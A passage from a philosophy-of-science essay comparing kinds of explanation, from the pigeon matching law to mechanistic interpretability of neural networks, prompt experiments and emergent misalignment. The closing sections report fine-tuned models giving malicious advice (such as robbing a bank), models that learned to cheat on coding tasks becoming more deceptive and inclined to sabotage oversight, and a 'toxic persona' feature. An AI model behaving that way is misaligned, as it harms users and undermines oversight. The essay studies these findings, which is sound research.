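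She proposes four norms to make such criticism effective. A community needs venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. It needs uptake, meaning that members respond to objections and sometimes change their minds. It needs public standards, including shared aims, methods and ethical rules, that critics can appeal to and also challenge. Finally, it needs tempered equality of intellectual authority. Lee and Schunn explain that this equality is "tempered" because people's authority may still vary with their intellectual capacity and education. Rolin (2021) points out that these norms apply to communities, not to individual scientists.

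A case from the study of primates shows why it matters who takes part in research. In *The Third Way*, a review of Longino's book *The Fate of Knowledge*, Kitcher (2002) reports that research on dominance before the 1970s concentrated on aggression between males. When more women entered the field, they showed that apparently subordinate males could reproduce successfully by making friends with females. Earlier researchers had hardly considered this explanation, so better statistics would not have helped them.

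Research on the matching law met these norms reasonably well. Killeen and Baum published their criticisms in the same journal as Herrnstein's original article, and later researchers adopted Baum's equation. But researchers who all study choice with variable-interval schedules and changeover delays may easily come to see matching as a general law of choice. Longino recognises that debate within a community can reinforce an assumption all its members share, so she also wants communities to be open to criticism from outside.

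Longino's norms cannot replace the other six standards because they concern when people are entitled to accept an explanation, not what makes it explanatory. An open and critical community could still mistake an accurate description for an explanation, and someone working alone could find the right explanation without telling anyone. Longino also allows that a theory can be acceptable in one community without having to be acceptable in another, so Stephen Ross's worry about relativism applies unless the communities share some tests, such as the intervention standard.

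Conformation, Longino's looser notion of correctness, is how well an account fits its object. As Kitcher explains it (he writes "conformity"), a statement conforms to its object if it is true, an image if it is accurate, and a model if it resembles its object in the appropriate respects and to the appropriate degree. A map of an underground railway conforms to the order of the stations but not to the distances between them. Likewise, the matching law conforms to how a pigeon divides its pecks, within about 8% in Herrnstein's experiment, but not to the order in which it makes them.

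Kitcher doubts that this change of vocabulary makes much difference, because one can always restate a partial fit as a true statement about how well and in what respects a model fits. He also sees no conflict between two models that fit different aspects of a system. He agrees with Longino if she means only that such models are partial, but if she means that correct accounts can be irreconcilable in some deeper way, he finds the idea a "mystery". The matching law supports Kitcher here, since its partial fit is easy to state exactly. Conformation also does not distinguish explanation from description, because a film of a pigeon conforms very closely to the pigeon's behaviour but does not explain it.

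### Too weak, or mechanistic in disguise

A mechanist could object that the six standards are too weak. The matching law takes rewards as input and gives responses such as pecks as output, and the animal could be anything from a fly to a monkey. Franklin-Hall calls such an account a global model and reports that the new mechanists do not count it as an explanation, because it treats the system as a black box. Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement would also exclude it.

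The objection is fair if the explanandum is why animals match. But a pigeon's change from two thirds to a half when someone slows the timer is a different explanandum, and the slower timer explains it. A mechanist who denies that the slower timer explains this change needs an argument that doesn't assume all explanations describe mechanisms.

The opposite objection is that the standards work only because they tacitly rely on mechanisms. Establishing the direction of dependence, for example, requires knowing how the timer and the food dispenser work. It is also hard to know how far the law will hold without knowing what produces matching. The dopamine experiment revealed a limit that nobody would have found by studying reward rates alone.

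This objection is partly right, because knowledge of mechanisms is often the best guide to how far a relation will hold. But scientists can also find these limits by varying the conditions, as Herrnstein did when he removed the changeover delay. They can establish the direction of dependence by changing the timer and watching how the pigeon responds, even if the apparatus is a sealed box. The standards require causal knowledge, which includes knowledge of mechanisms but is not limited to it.

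### Which parts, and at which level?

Franklin-Hall argues that the mechanistic standard is incomplete. Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitters at one end when it receives them at the other. Textbooks explain this by describing how channels in the membrane open, let in charged particles and pass on an electrical change. She then constructs three poor explanations that also describe organised parts changing over time.

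Franklin-Hall examines whether mechanists' rules exclude three explanations of neurotransmitter release that mechanists want to reject. The first cites a vibration of the membrane that always occurs when neurotransmitters arrive but has no effect on their release. The second divides the cell into four chunks and says that a change in each chunk causes a change in the next. The third describes every atom.

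To exclude the vibration, mechanists need to distinguish causes from correlations. Craver and Glennan use Woodward's theory for this, which works well enough but does not depend on mechanisms. Machamer and the philosopher Jim Bogen appeal to activities instead, but they offer no general account of what makes something an activity, so in practice they must rely on what competent scientists count as one.

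The quarter-neurons are more troublesome because they are real and their changes do cause the release. Craver requires that a component has stable properties and exists under normal conditions, and that researchers can detect it in several independent ways and use it to change other things. Quarter-neurons meet all four conditions. They also pass his mutual manipulability test, since interfering with a quarter can stop the release, and exposing the cell to neurotransmitters changes every quarter. Mechanists could reply that good parts are the ones scientists use. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species, which may be correct but is not very informative.

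Many mechanists would reject the atomic description because they think an explanation should go only one level down, from the cell to its immediate components. But to apply this rule, one must already be able to tell a genuine component from a mere chunk. It is also unclear why one should stop at one level. If describing the cell's components improves an explanation, describing the components of those components should presumably improve it further, all the way down to atoms. Franklin-Hall calls the mechanistic framework "a story half-told" rather than mistaken.

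Her criticism weakens the charge that only pluralists have loose standards, but it doesn't show that the pluralists' standards are good enough. Those standards do help with the quarter-neuron example. The model with four chunks gives the right answer about what happens if someone destroys the second quarter, but the textbook model also covers what happens when a drug blocks calcium channels or the solution contains no sodium. The textbook model therefore answers more of the questions researchers ask about the cell, which seems a better reason to prefer it than the claim that channels are real parts and quarters are not.

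A complete atomic model would answer all these questions and many more, so a standard that only counted correct answers would favour it. The level standard is meant to prevent this by excluding details that make no difference to the explanandum. Mechanists face the same problem, and those who follow Woodward can give a similar reply, but Franklin-Hall has criticised that reply elsewhere, and neither side has an agreed rule for choosing the right amount of detail. In practice, researchers can change one detail while keeping the rest constant and see whether the behaviour changes, which makes the choice of level partly an experimental matter.

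### One standard or several?

Behavioural scientists could use several independent standards, or one interventionist standard that covers mechanistic explanations as a special case. Woodward's theory points towards the single standard. A mechanistic explanation would then differ from the matching law because it shows the effects of changing a system's parts as well as its surroundings. Meyer relied on a similar idea when he defended the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model. Chemero and Silberstein consider dynamical and mechanistic explanation different in form, but their proposed test of what would have happened in other circumstances could easily apply to both.

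Kaplan and Craver accept interventions as a guide to causes but add the mapping requirement, so for them a model can pass the interventionist test and still fail to explain. Machamer and Bogen do not want a general theory of causes. Longino lets each community's aims determine which kinds of truth it looks for, and adds norms for criticism. Lange, Batterman and Rice think that some explanations are not causal, so for them no interventionist standard could cover every explanation.

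The matching law is explanatory mainly because it correctly answers questions about interventions and gets the direction of dependence right. Its stability and generality indicate how widely it can be used, and a successful novel prediction is evidence that it is correct. The law must also meet the level standard, but researchers can apply that standard by testing which details make a difference. Longino's norms help people decide whether to trust the results. These standards do not require a separate kind of explanation for the behavioural sciences.

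Intervention is needed even when an explanation rests on a theorem, such as Loewenstein and Seung's proof that a certain type of learning rule leads to matching. The proof doesn't establish whether flies learn in that way, and Rajagopalan and colleagues had to interfere with the dopamine signal to find out.

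## Looking inside AI models: how far mechanistic explanation reaches

Artificial neural networks are an unusually favourable case for mechanistic explanation because researchers can read every number in them exactly, change any of those numbers, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. In a fly's brain, researchers can record and change only a small part at a time.

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The units form layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. Engineers choose the layout, but a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. In a language model, the input is text divided into tokens (words or pieces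 of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers. Someone who has them all can calculate what the model will do with a given text without knowing why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will but does not understand the system the atoms make up. Calculating the output for one input at a time doesn't show which differences between inputs matter, or what the model will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

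### Changing parts and watching the output

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by finding the internal components and computations that produce it. Researchers choose a behaviour, look for components that might be responsible, change them, and watch the output. They may set a component's activity to zero or replace it with activity recorded while the network processed a different input. A component can be a single unit, a pattern of activity across many units, or a circuit, which is a subset of the network's units and connections.

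In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) describe an early success. Chris Olah and his colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found units that respond to curves. They traced the connections backwards and identified a circuit that spans five layers and includes about 50,000 weights. Units near the input detect edges, and later units combine these into short lines and then into curves. To check whether the units were responding only to particular curved objects, the team tested them with artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. One researcher then set the weights of a blank network by hand to carry out the same steps, and it responded to images much as the original did.

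Kästner and Crook think that AI research should aim for mechanistic explanations because explanations of single decisions don't show how a system will behave in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the most important part of the picture would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found units inside CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to predict.

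Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, also recommends decomposition and localisation, and considers whether a neural network is a mechanism. A strict mechanist might object that a network is a piece of mathematics that many different computers can run, and that a full explanation would have to describe the hardware. Rabiza replies that an explanation without the hardware can count as a mechanism sketch. The word "sketch" seems too modest for most purposes, since the hardware makes no difference to why CLIP called the apple a phone. But hardware does matter for some questions, as Rabiza points out, such as whether a self-driving car can process an image in time.

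### How language models look up a name in a list

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) explains how more recent language models retrieve a name that was paired with a word earlier in the prompt. Suppose a model receives the prompt "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam, Cara loves tea and Dan loves figs. Who loves figs?" and answers "Dan". It could have found the name by its position in the fourth pair (the positional mechanism), by the word that goes with it, "figs" (the lexical mechanism), or by a direct pointer to the name (the reflexive mechanism). All three lead to "Dan", so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used.

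To separate them, the researchers transplanted activity from one run of the model into another. A simplified version of the experiment would use a second prompt with the same words in different pairs: "Bob loves tea, Cara loves pie, Ann loves jam and Dan loves figs. Who loves pie?" The correct answer is Cara, in the second pair. The researcher records the activity at the last token of this prompt and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the first prompt. The model's answer to the first prompt then depends on what the transplanted activity contains.

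| What the transplanted activity contains | Answer to the first prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Dan |
| The position "second pair" | Bob |
| The word "pie" | Ann |
| A pointer to the name "Cara" | Cara |

The transplant has to come before the model looks up the name, because a later transplant would carry the finished answer across. The researchers therefore used the last layer at which a transplant did not copy the answer. One or two layers later, copying became the most common result.

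The researchers found that the models used all three mechanisms, and that the effects added up. Earlier work on short lists had pointed to position alone. But as the lists grew from 3 to 20 groups of words, the positional mechanism got worse at picking out items in the middle, and the other two compensated. A formula combining all three had 95% agreement with the probabilities the models gave to possible next tokens.

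That figure applies only to looking things up in lists, a tiny part of what a language model does. It also comes from prompts designed to make the mechanisms give different answers. In ordinary prompts they give the same answer, and the researchers only suspect that the three together then overwhelmingly determine it. The explanation doesn't cover how earlier layers produce the information about position. Still, it identifies what the activity at one place in the network contains, and it correctly predicts the effects of changing that activity. But an explanation that describes a mechanism can fail in new conditions. An earlier one, based on position alone, held for short lists but failed for long ones, much as strict matching in pigeons depended on the changeover delay.

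### Features that spread and split

The researchers who studied curves were lucky that single units responded to curves. Many units respond to several unrelated things, and many properties of the input have no unit of their own. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many researchers now expect to find "features" spread across many units. Here, "feature" means a pattern inside the network, though they point out that it can also mean the property of the input that the pattern represents, such as legal language.

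A network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers call this superposition. For example, two units can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, and the reading along each of the others is cos 120° = −0.5. If later units replace negative readings with zero, only the first feature registers. If the first and second features are both present with strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the signal is weaker. Superposition therefore works well when features seldom occur together. Explaining such a network one unit at a time fails, because each unit helps represent several features.

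Researchers often recover the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Rabiza describes a study at the AI company Anthropic that applied this method to a layer of 512 units in a small language model and obtained more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to Hebrew text or statements about nutrition. A person who did not know which items were features and which were units found the features much easier to interpret. Activating a feature also changed the model's output in predictable ways.

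The experimenter chooses the length of the list, however, and this affects which features appear. A short list might have one feature for legal language, while a longer one might have separate features for contracts and court rulings. Researchers call this feature splitting. If they assume the network has one true set of features, they have no principled way to decide which list is correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that this assumption is mistaken. Biologists study mechanisms in organs, cells and molecules without thinking that only one of these levels is real. Similarly, the best way to divide a network may depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or understand how it generalises.

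This is a good reply as long as the features at each level have effects of their own. If activating the features for contracts and for court rulings changes the output in different ways, the longer list answers a question that the shorter one cannot, and both can be accurate. But some features may be products of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that many of the features these methods extract may have no causal role or may be illusory. Among the method's failure modes, it lists splitting and features that change when training starts from different random numbers. A feature that appears with only one random start and has no effect on the output is not part of another level of the mechanism.

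### Many explanations of one small network

A more troubling result concerns networks so small that researchers can check every possible explanation. Many of them compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a network has inputs *a* and *b* and these four units:

*p* = max(0, *a* − *b*)

*q* = max(0, *b* − *a*)

*r* = max(0, *a* + *b*)

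*s* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

It calculates the total *p* + *q* + *r* − 2*s* and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| *a*, *b* | *p* + *q* | *r* − 2*s* | Total | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network still gets every answer right with only *p* and *q*, so someone could conclude that it checks for "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". It also gets every answer right with only *r* and *s*, so someone else could conclude that it checks for "at least one, but not both". Both explanations pass if the test is whether an explanation's circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself.

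Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks. They ran two tests on a network that had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly. In the first, they enumerated the network's circuits and found 85 that gave every answer correctly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit together in the same way as the units. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, making about 45,500 in all.

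The second test started from an algorithm instead of a circuit. The researchers took two ways of computing XOR with logic gates and searched for groups of units whose activity corresponded to the gates. To check a match, they changed the value of a gate in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. This is a problem for the interventionist standard, because all 159 explanations correctly predicted the results of every intervention the researchers used to test them.

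As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units, but the effect stopped at about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that language models, which are much larger and learn far more varied tasks, may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale has to show why.

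The large totals probably overstate the number of serious rivals, since two circuits can count as different when one just has an extra connection. The more significant result is that two different algorithms both passed the intervention test. But that test ignores whatever an algorithm leaves out. In the four-unit example, the explanation by *p* and *q* omits *r* and *s*, which also contribute to the total. A stricter test would require an explanation to account for every unit, or to show that the ones it leaves out make no difference. Only an explanation that included both pairs would then pass. Méloux and colleagues recommend moving towards stricter tests of this kind, though they haven't shown that one would leave a single explanation for a trained network. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one.

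### One computation, many descriptions

Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the method of simplifying fixed, and still found conflicting explanations. The mild claim that different questions need different answers therefore doesn't account for their result.

It looks more like Longino's claim that several incongruent accounts of the same behaviour can be correct. But she traces the incongruence to causes that each approach leaves unmeasured, and in a six-unit network everything is measured. The interpretations are different summaries of the same undisputed numbers. In the four-unit example, *r* is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher can describe the unit as an OR gate by grouping 1 and 2 together, or as a counter by keeping them apart. Both descriptions are true, and they conflict only if someone claims that one of them is what the unit "really" computes. Kitcher's reply to Longino works here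 too, because one can state exactly how each description fits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a different view. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace a continuous chain of causes, and are open to refutation. They think that a trained network already contains one underlying explanation of its behaviour, the computation that leads from input to output. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not only its outputs, match those of the network. By that standard, the two halves of the four-unit network are each unfaithful, which seems right.

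But their standard doesn't select one best description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation must compress the computation into something people can understand, and that the right amount of compression depends on what those people already know and want to do. Guaranteeing safety might require much more precision than roughly adjusting the model's tone. Their view is close to that of Williams and colleagues, who want researchers to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. One can consistently hold that a network performs one computation and that there are many accurate ways to divide it up.

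This pluralism is limited to different decompositions, and Williams and colleagues explicitly want mechanistic explanations. They also want researchers to use studies of behaviour, but mainly to find out what needs explaining and to test ideas about mechanisms. Their argument therefore gives little support to Chemero and Silberstein's claim that an explanation can do without a mechanism.

### Are networks too complex?

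Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the whole project of explaining AI models mechanistically is misguided. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections, and that scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, do not predict the weather by following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, can be explained briefly enough for a person to grasp. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A short explanation will also tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

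The argument about size is convincing for a model as a whole, but most mechanistic explanations concern a single behaviour. The curve circuit has about 50,000 weights, yet a few sentences described it well enough for someone to rebuild it. The comparison with the weather doesn't rule out mechanisms either. Meteorologists explain storms by describing how fronts and air currents interact, and these are parts of the atmosphere, though not molecules. Like Silberstein and Chemero's argument from nonlinearity, this objection defeats explanations that start from the smallest parts but leaves open whether larger parts have identifiable roles.

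The record of failures is more persuasive. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a method for highlighting the important parts of an image that gave nearly the same result after researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. In 2023, a team at the AI company DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task, and found a group of components that seemed responsible. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components accounted for less of the behaviour. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the method did worse than a simple alternative at detecting harmful requests.

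Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers find a pattern of activity across many units that correlates with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken that pattern. Kästner and Crook count this as mechanistic interpretability, so part of the disagreement is about terminology. The method identifies a cause inside the network, but it doesn't describe how the network produces the pattern or how later layers use it. By Machamer and colleagues' standard, it therefore gives at most a mechanism sketch.

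Barez and colleagues consider the present obstacles serious but not fundamental. One is that an explanation may describe a real cause of a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only why a model produced one particular token, and researchers still find it difficult to explain behaviour that develops over many tokens, such as a long argument or a plan. Finally, finding a mechanism doesn't always let researchers control the behaviour, partly because other components can take over when they disable one, and this weakens the practical case for mechanistic explanation.

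None of these findings shows that decomposition fails in neural networks. Although the networks are thoroughly nonlinear, researchers have found parts with specific roles and predicted the effects of changing them. In the XOR networks, decomposition succeeded too easily, because explanations could pass the tests even when they left out working parts. But the successes are partial, and how useful they are depends on the question. Researchers can give a good mechanistic explanation of why a model picked Bob from a list after a transplant, but not yet of why it agrees with a user's mistake at the end of a long conversation. Kästner and Crook are right that only further attempts will show how much of a network can be explained this way.

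Some questions would remain even if those attempts succeeded. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people usually deal with AI systems, in which a model may use tools or work with other models. If an assistant gives a wrong answer because a search engine returned an outdated page, a complete account of the model's circuits would explain how the model processed the page but not why the search engine returned it.

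## Explaining AI systems from their behaviour and training

Many explanations of AI behaviour cite causes outside the model, such as an outdated search result, the wording of a request or the text the model learned from. Others cite a character that the model has taken on, or its beliefs and aims. All of these explanations are non-mechanistic, and researchers can often test them more easily on a language model than on a person, since they can change a single word and ask again.

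### Experiments with prompts

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that experiments with prompts, the text people give a language model, are a behavioural science. In their view, AI researchers look down on this work because they confuse prompt science with prompt engineering. A prompt engineer looks for the wording that works best for one model and one task, often by trial and error, and need not know why it works. A prompt scientist varies prompts systematically to find regularities in what models produce, and makes claims that could turn out to be false.

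One such claim is that models solve more mathematical problems if the prompt ends with "let's think step by step". In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported that this phrase raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The result meets the intervention standard, because the researchers added the phrase and the accuracy changed. It helps explain why the model solved a problem that it had failed without the phrase, but not why the phrase helps. The model may be imitating texts in which people reason carefully and reach correct answers, or it may benefit from the extra computation of a longer reply. Experiments could separate these possibilities, for example by replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length.

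Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, treat a behaviour as a partial explanation of a model. By a behaviour they mean a rule that predicts some aspect of the output from the input, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. They measure how much the rule explains by the information it gives about the output:

*I*(*M*; *B*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* | *B*)

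Here *H*(*M*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the model's output, and *H*(*M* | *B*) is the uncertainty that remains after we know what the rule predicts. Suppose a model answers "yes" to half of a set of questions, so the uncertainty about each answer is 1 bit. A rule predicts that the model will say "yes" to leading questions and "no" to the others, and both predictions are right 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the rule provides 0.53 bits of information about each answer.

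This measures prediction, and a barometer would also score well on it. If the true answer to the leading questions also happened to be "yes", the rule would score 0.53 bits even if the wording had no effect. To test whether the wording has an effect, a researcher has to change it while keeping the facts the same. Holtzman and colleagues recognise a different problem with their measure. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a copy of it predicts every output without explaining any of them, so they also want the rule to be simple.

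Behavioural rules have an advantage over mechanistic explanations when the technology changes. Holtzman and colleagues imagine a "Newformer", a model that works quite differently from today's language models. Explanations based on the old models' circuits would probably not apply to it, but researchers could immediately test whether it repeats itself in the same situations as the old models. Behavioural findings also guide the search for mechanisms. For example, researchers noticed that language models copy from earlier in their input, and others later found the components that do the copying.

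Small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's output, and critics distrust prompting for this reason. Holtzman and Tan reply that this sensitivity is a nuisance for engineers but useful to scientists, because it reveals what affects the model. They are right if researchers vary the wording and report the variation, but their argument does not justify a study that used a single prompt.

A harder problem is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) discusses when a language model's behaviour makes it a good model of human thinking. In one study it describes, researchers converted a visual reasoning test into grids of digits and found that language models did about as well as people, but the models might have solved the puzzles in a very different way. Shah and colleagues therefore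 want tests for which rival theories predict different results, and comparisons between models that differ in known ways. They also warn that a model's answers may reflect a general tendency to say "yes", or the way it follows instructions, rather than the ability being studied.

Prompt experiments can establish which features of an input affect a model's answer, but they identify the process behind the answer only when rival processes would lead to different answers. For example, when a model looks up a name in a list, three mechanisms ordinarily give the same answer, and researchers told them apart by transplanting internal activity. Holtzman and Tan accept that prompting and mechanistic interpretability complement each other.

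### What the training objective explains

In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues explained some of GPT-4's successes and failures by what it had been trained to do. Language models first learn to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet. McCoy's group reasoned that such a model should do better when a task is common in that text, and also when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.

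They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet, so a shift of three turns A into D. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Holtzman and Tan note that the model coped with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with other shifts. They add that it decoded messages better than it encoded them, which fits the explanation because decoding produces ordinary English and encoding produces gibberish.

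The likelihood of the answer could matter when a model decodes imperfectly. Suppose its decoding leaves two candidates, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the mud". The coded letters favour "mud" by five to one, but sentences ending in "mat" are 50 times as common. Combining the two gives odds of ten to one in favour of "mat", even though "mud" is correct. A program that shifts each letter exactly would output "mud" however common either sentence was.

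The comparison between shifts is good because a shift of 12 is no harder for such a program than a shift of 13. Shifting by 13 twice restores the original letter, so encoding and decoding are the same operation, which could also explain the result for 13 but not for 1 or 3. The more important limitation is that McCoy's group varied the prompts, not the training, so they had to infer that the frequency of the ciphers on the internet was responsible. A direct test would train two models on texts that differed only in how often each shift appeared.

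The 2023 scores are now out of date. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models in many cases, but probability still affected it. It performed better on likely texts and common tasks, and used fewer reasoning tokens on them. A newer model that writes and runs a short program to decode the message could avoid the effect altogether, so the 2023 results don't establish a limit on language models in general.

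Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, are right that a simple training objective does not guarantee a simple result. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces, and it produced a brain that can do algebra. People sometimes infer from the training objective that a model which merely learned to predict text cannot really reason or understand. Keller and Eisenmann reject this inference as a misconception about what optimisation can produce. The training objective helps explain which tasks are hard for a model, but it does not show what procedures the model learned to do them.

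### Explanations from mathematics

Sometimes the training objective allows an explanation by proof. Suppose that in the training text, "The coin landed" is followed by "heads" with frequency *q* and by "tails" otherwise. If a model gives "heads" the probability *p*, its average penalty during training is

*L*(*p*) = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*. With *q* = 0.7, the penalty is about 0.61 if the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.7, and about 1.39 at 0.99. So a model that has fully learned from this text will give "heads" a probability of 70%, whatever its internal design. If it picks words according to their probabilities, it will write "tails" about three times in ten, even though "heads" is always the better guess.

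This proof explains why very different models would behave alike here, which would be hard to see from a list of their weights. But it applies only to a model that has reached the minimum and has had no other kind of training. Later training that rewards helpful answers may push the probability well away from 70%. As with the proof that certain learning rules lead to matching, we need evidence to tell whether a particular model meets the conditions.

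The philosopher Stefan Buijsman applies the idea of mathematical explanation more widely. He argues that a trained model is a mathematical function, so an explanation of why it gives a certain output for a certain input is mathematical, not causal. For example, a bank's model might subtract an applicant's debts from half their income, both in thousands of pounds, and approve the loan if the result is over 10. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 15 scores 5, and the bank refuses. The formula implies that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been above 50 or their debts below 10.

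That is a good explanation of the refusal, and it would be the same on any computer. It may still depend on causes, because the bank runs the formula on a machine, and typing in a different income causes a different decision. Either way, the formula doesn't explain why the bank weighs debts so heavily, or show what would happen if the applicant took a second job, which might raise both income and debts.

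### Emergent misalignment

Explanations by character came to prominence after a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they gave the already trained model further training on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. Each example was a request for programming help with a reply that contained insecure code and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20% of the time on a selection of these questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley's group called this "emergent misalignment".

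One explanation is that the examples taught the model to write as a certain kind of character. Someone who secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious, and a malicious person gives bad answers on other subjects too. Betley's group found evidence for this. When they changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. The code was still insecure, but a helpful teacher would also provide it for a class.

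Suppose the replies come from either a careful adviser, who gives harmful advice once in a thousand replies, or a malicious one, who gives it half the time, and that the odds start at 10,000 to 1 in favour of the careful adviser. Each harmful reply multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.001, or 500. After one harmful reply, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the careful adviser. After a second, they are 25 to 1 in favour of the malicious one. A narrow set of examples can therefore be strong evidence about a broad character. In the security class, both advisers would supply the code, so the odds would hardly change.

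"It gives malicious answers because it has adopted a malicious character" could still be an empty redescription, like "he hit her because he is aggressive". The test is whether it correctly predicts new cases. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) examined several in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI. If a malicious character is responsible, harmful advice on any subject should have the same effect as insecure code. They produced 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. All the sets of bad advice caused broad misalignment, and the corresponding sets of good advice did not. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on incorrect car advice began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi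 scheme and counterfeiting.

The loss of safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, cannot fully explain why fine-tuning made models broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested this rival explanation by repeating the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of a few narrow problems. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned too.

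Reasoning models also became misaligned in many areas when reinforcement learning rewarded them for incorrect answers. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each, so these models hadn't copied the tone of a malicious text. In their written reasoning, some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona, while the original model often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT.

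The effect has limits, though. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Most of the clear results come from training on bad advice that another model wrote for the purpose.

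The odds are also a poor guide to how training works. About 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. If the model were adding up evidence about its author, 200 good replies could not outweigh thousands of bad ones. The idea of a character helps explain why the misalignment is broad, but not why it is so easy to reverse.

### The features behind the character

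Wang and colleagues next used a sparse autoencoder to describe the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer in terms of 2.1 million features, and compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, they selected the ten that most affected misalignment when changed. They named each of these features based on the texts that activated it most.

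The most effective feature was one they called "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned copies. The researchers limited the strength of these changes so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever the subject of the bad advice.

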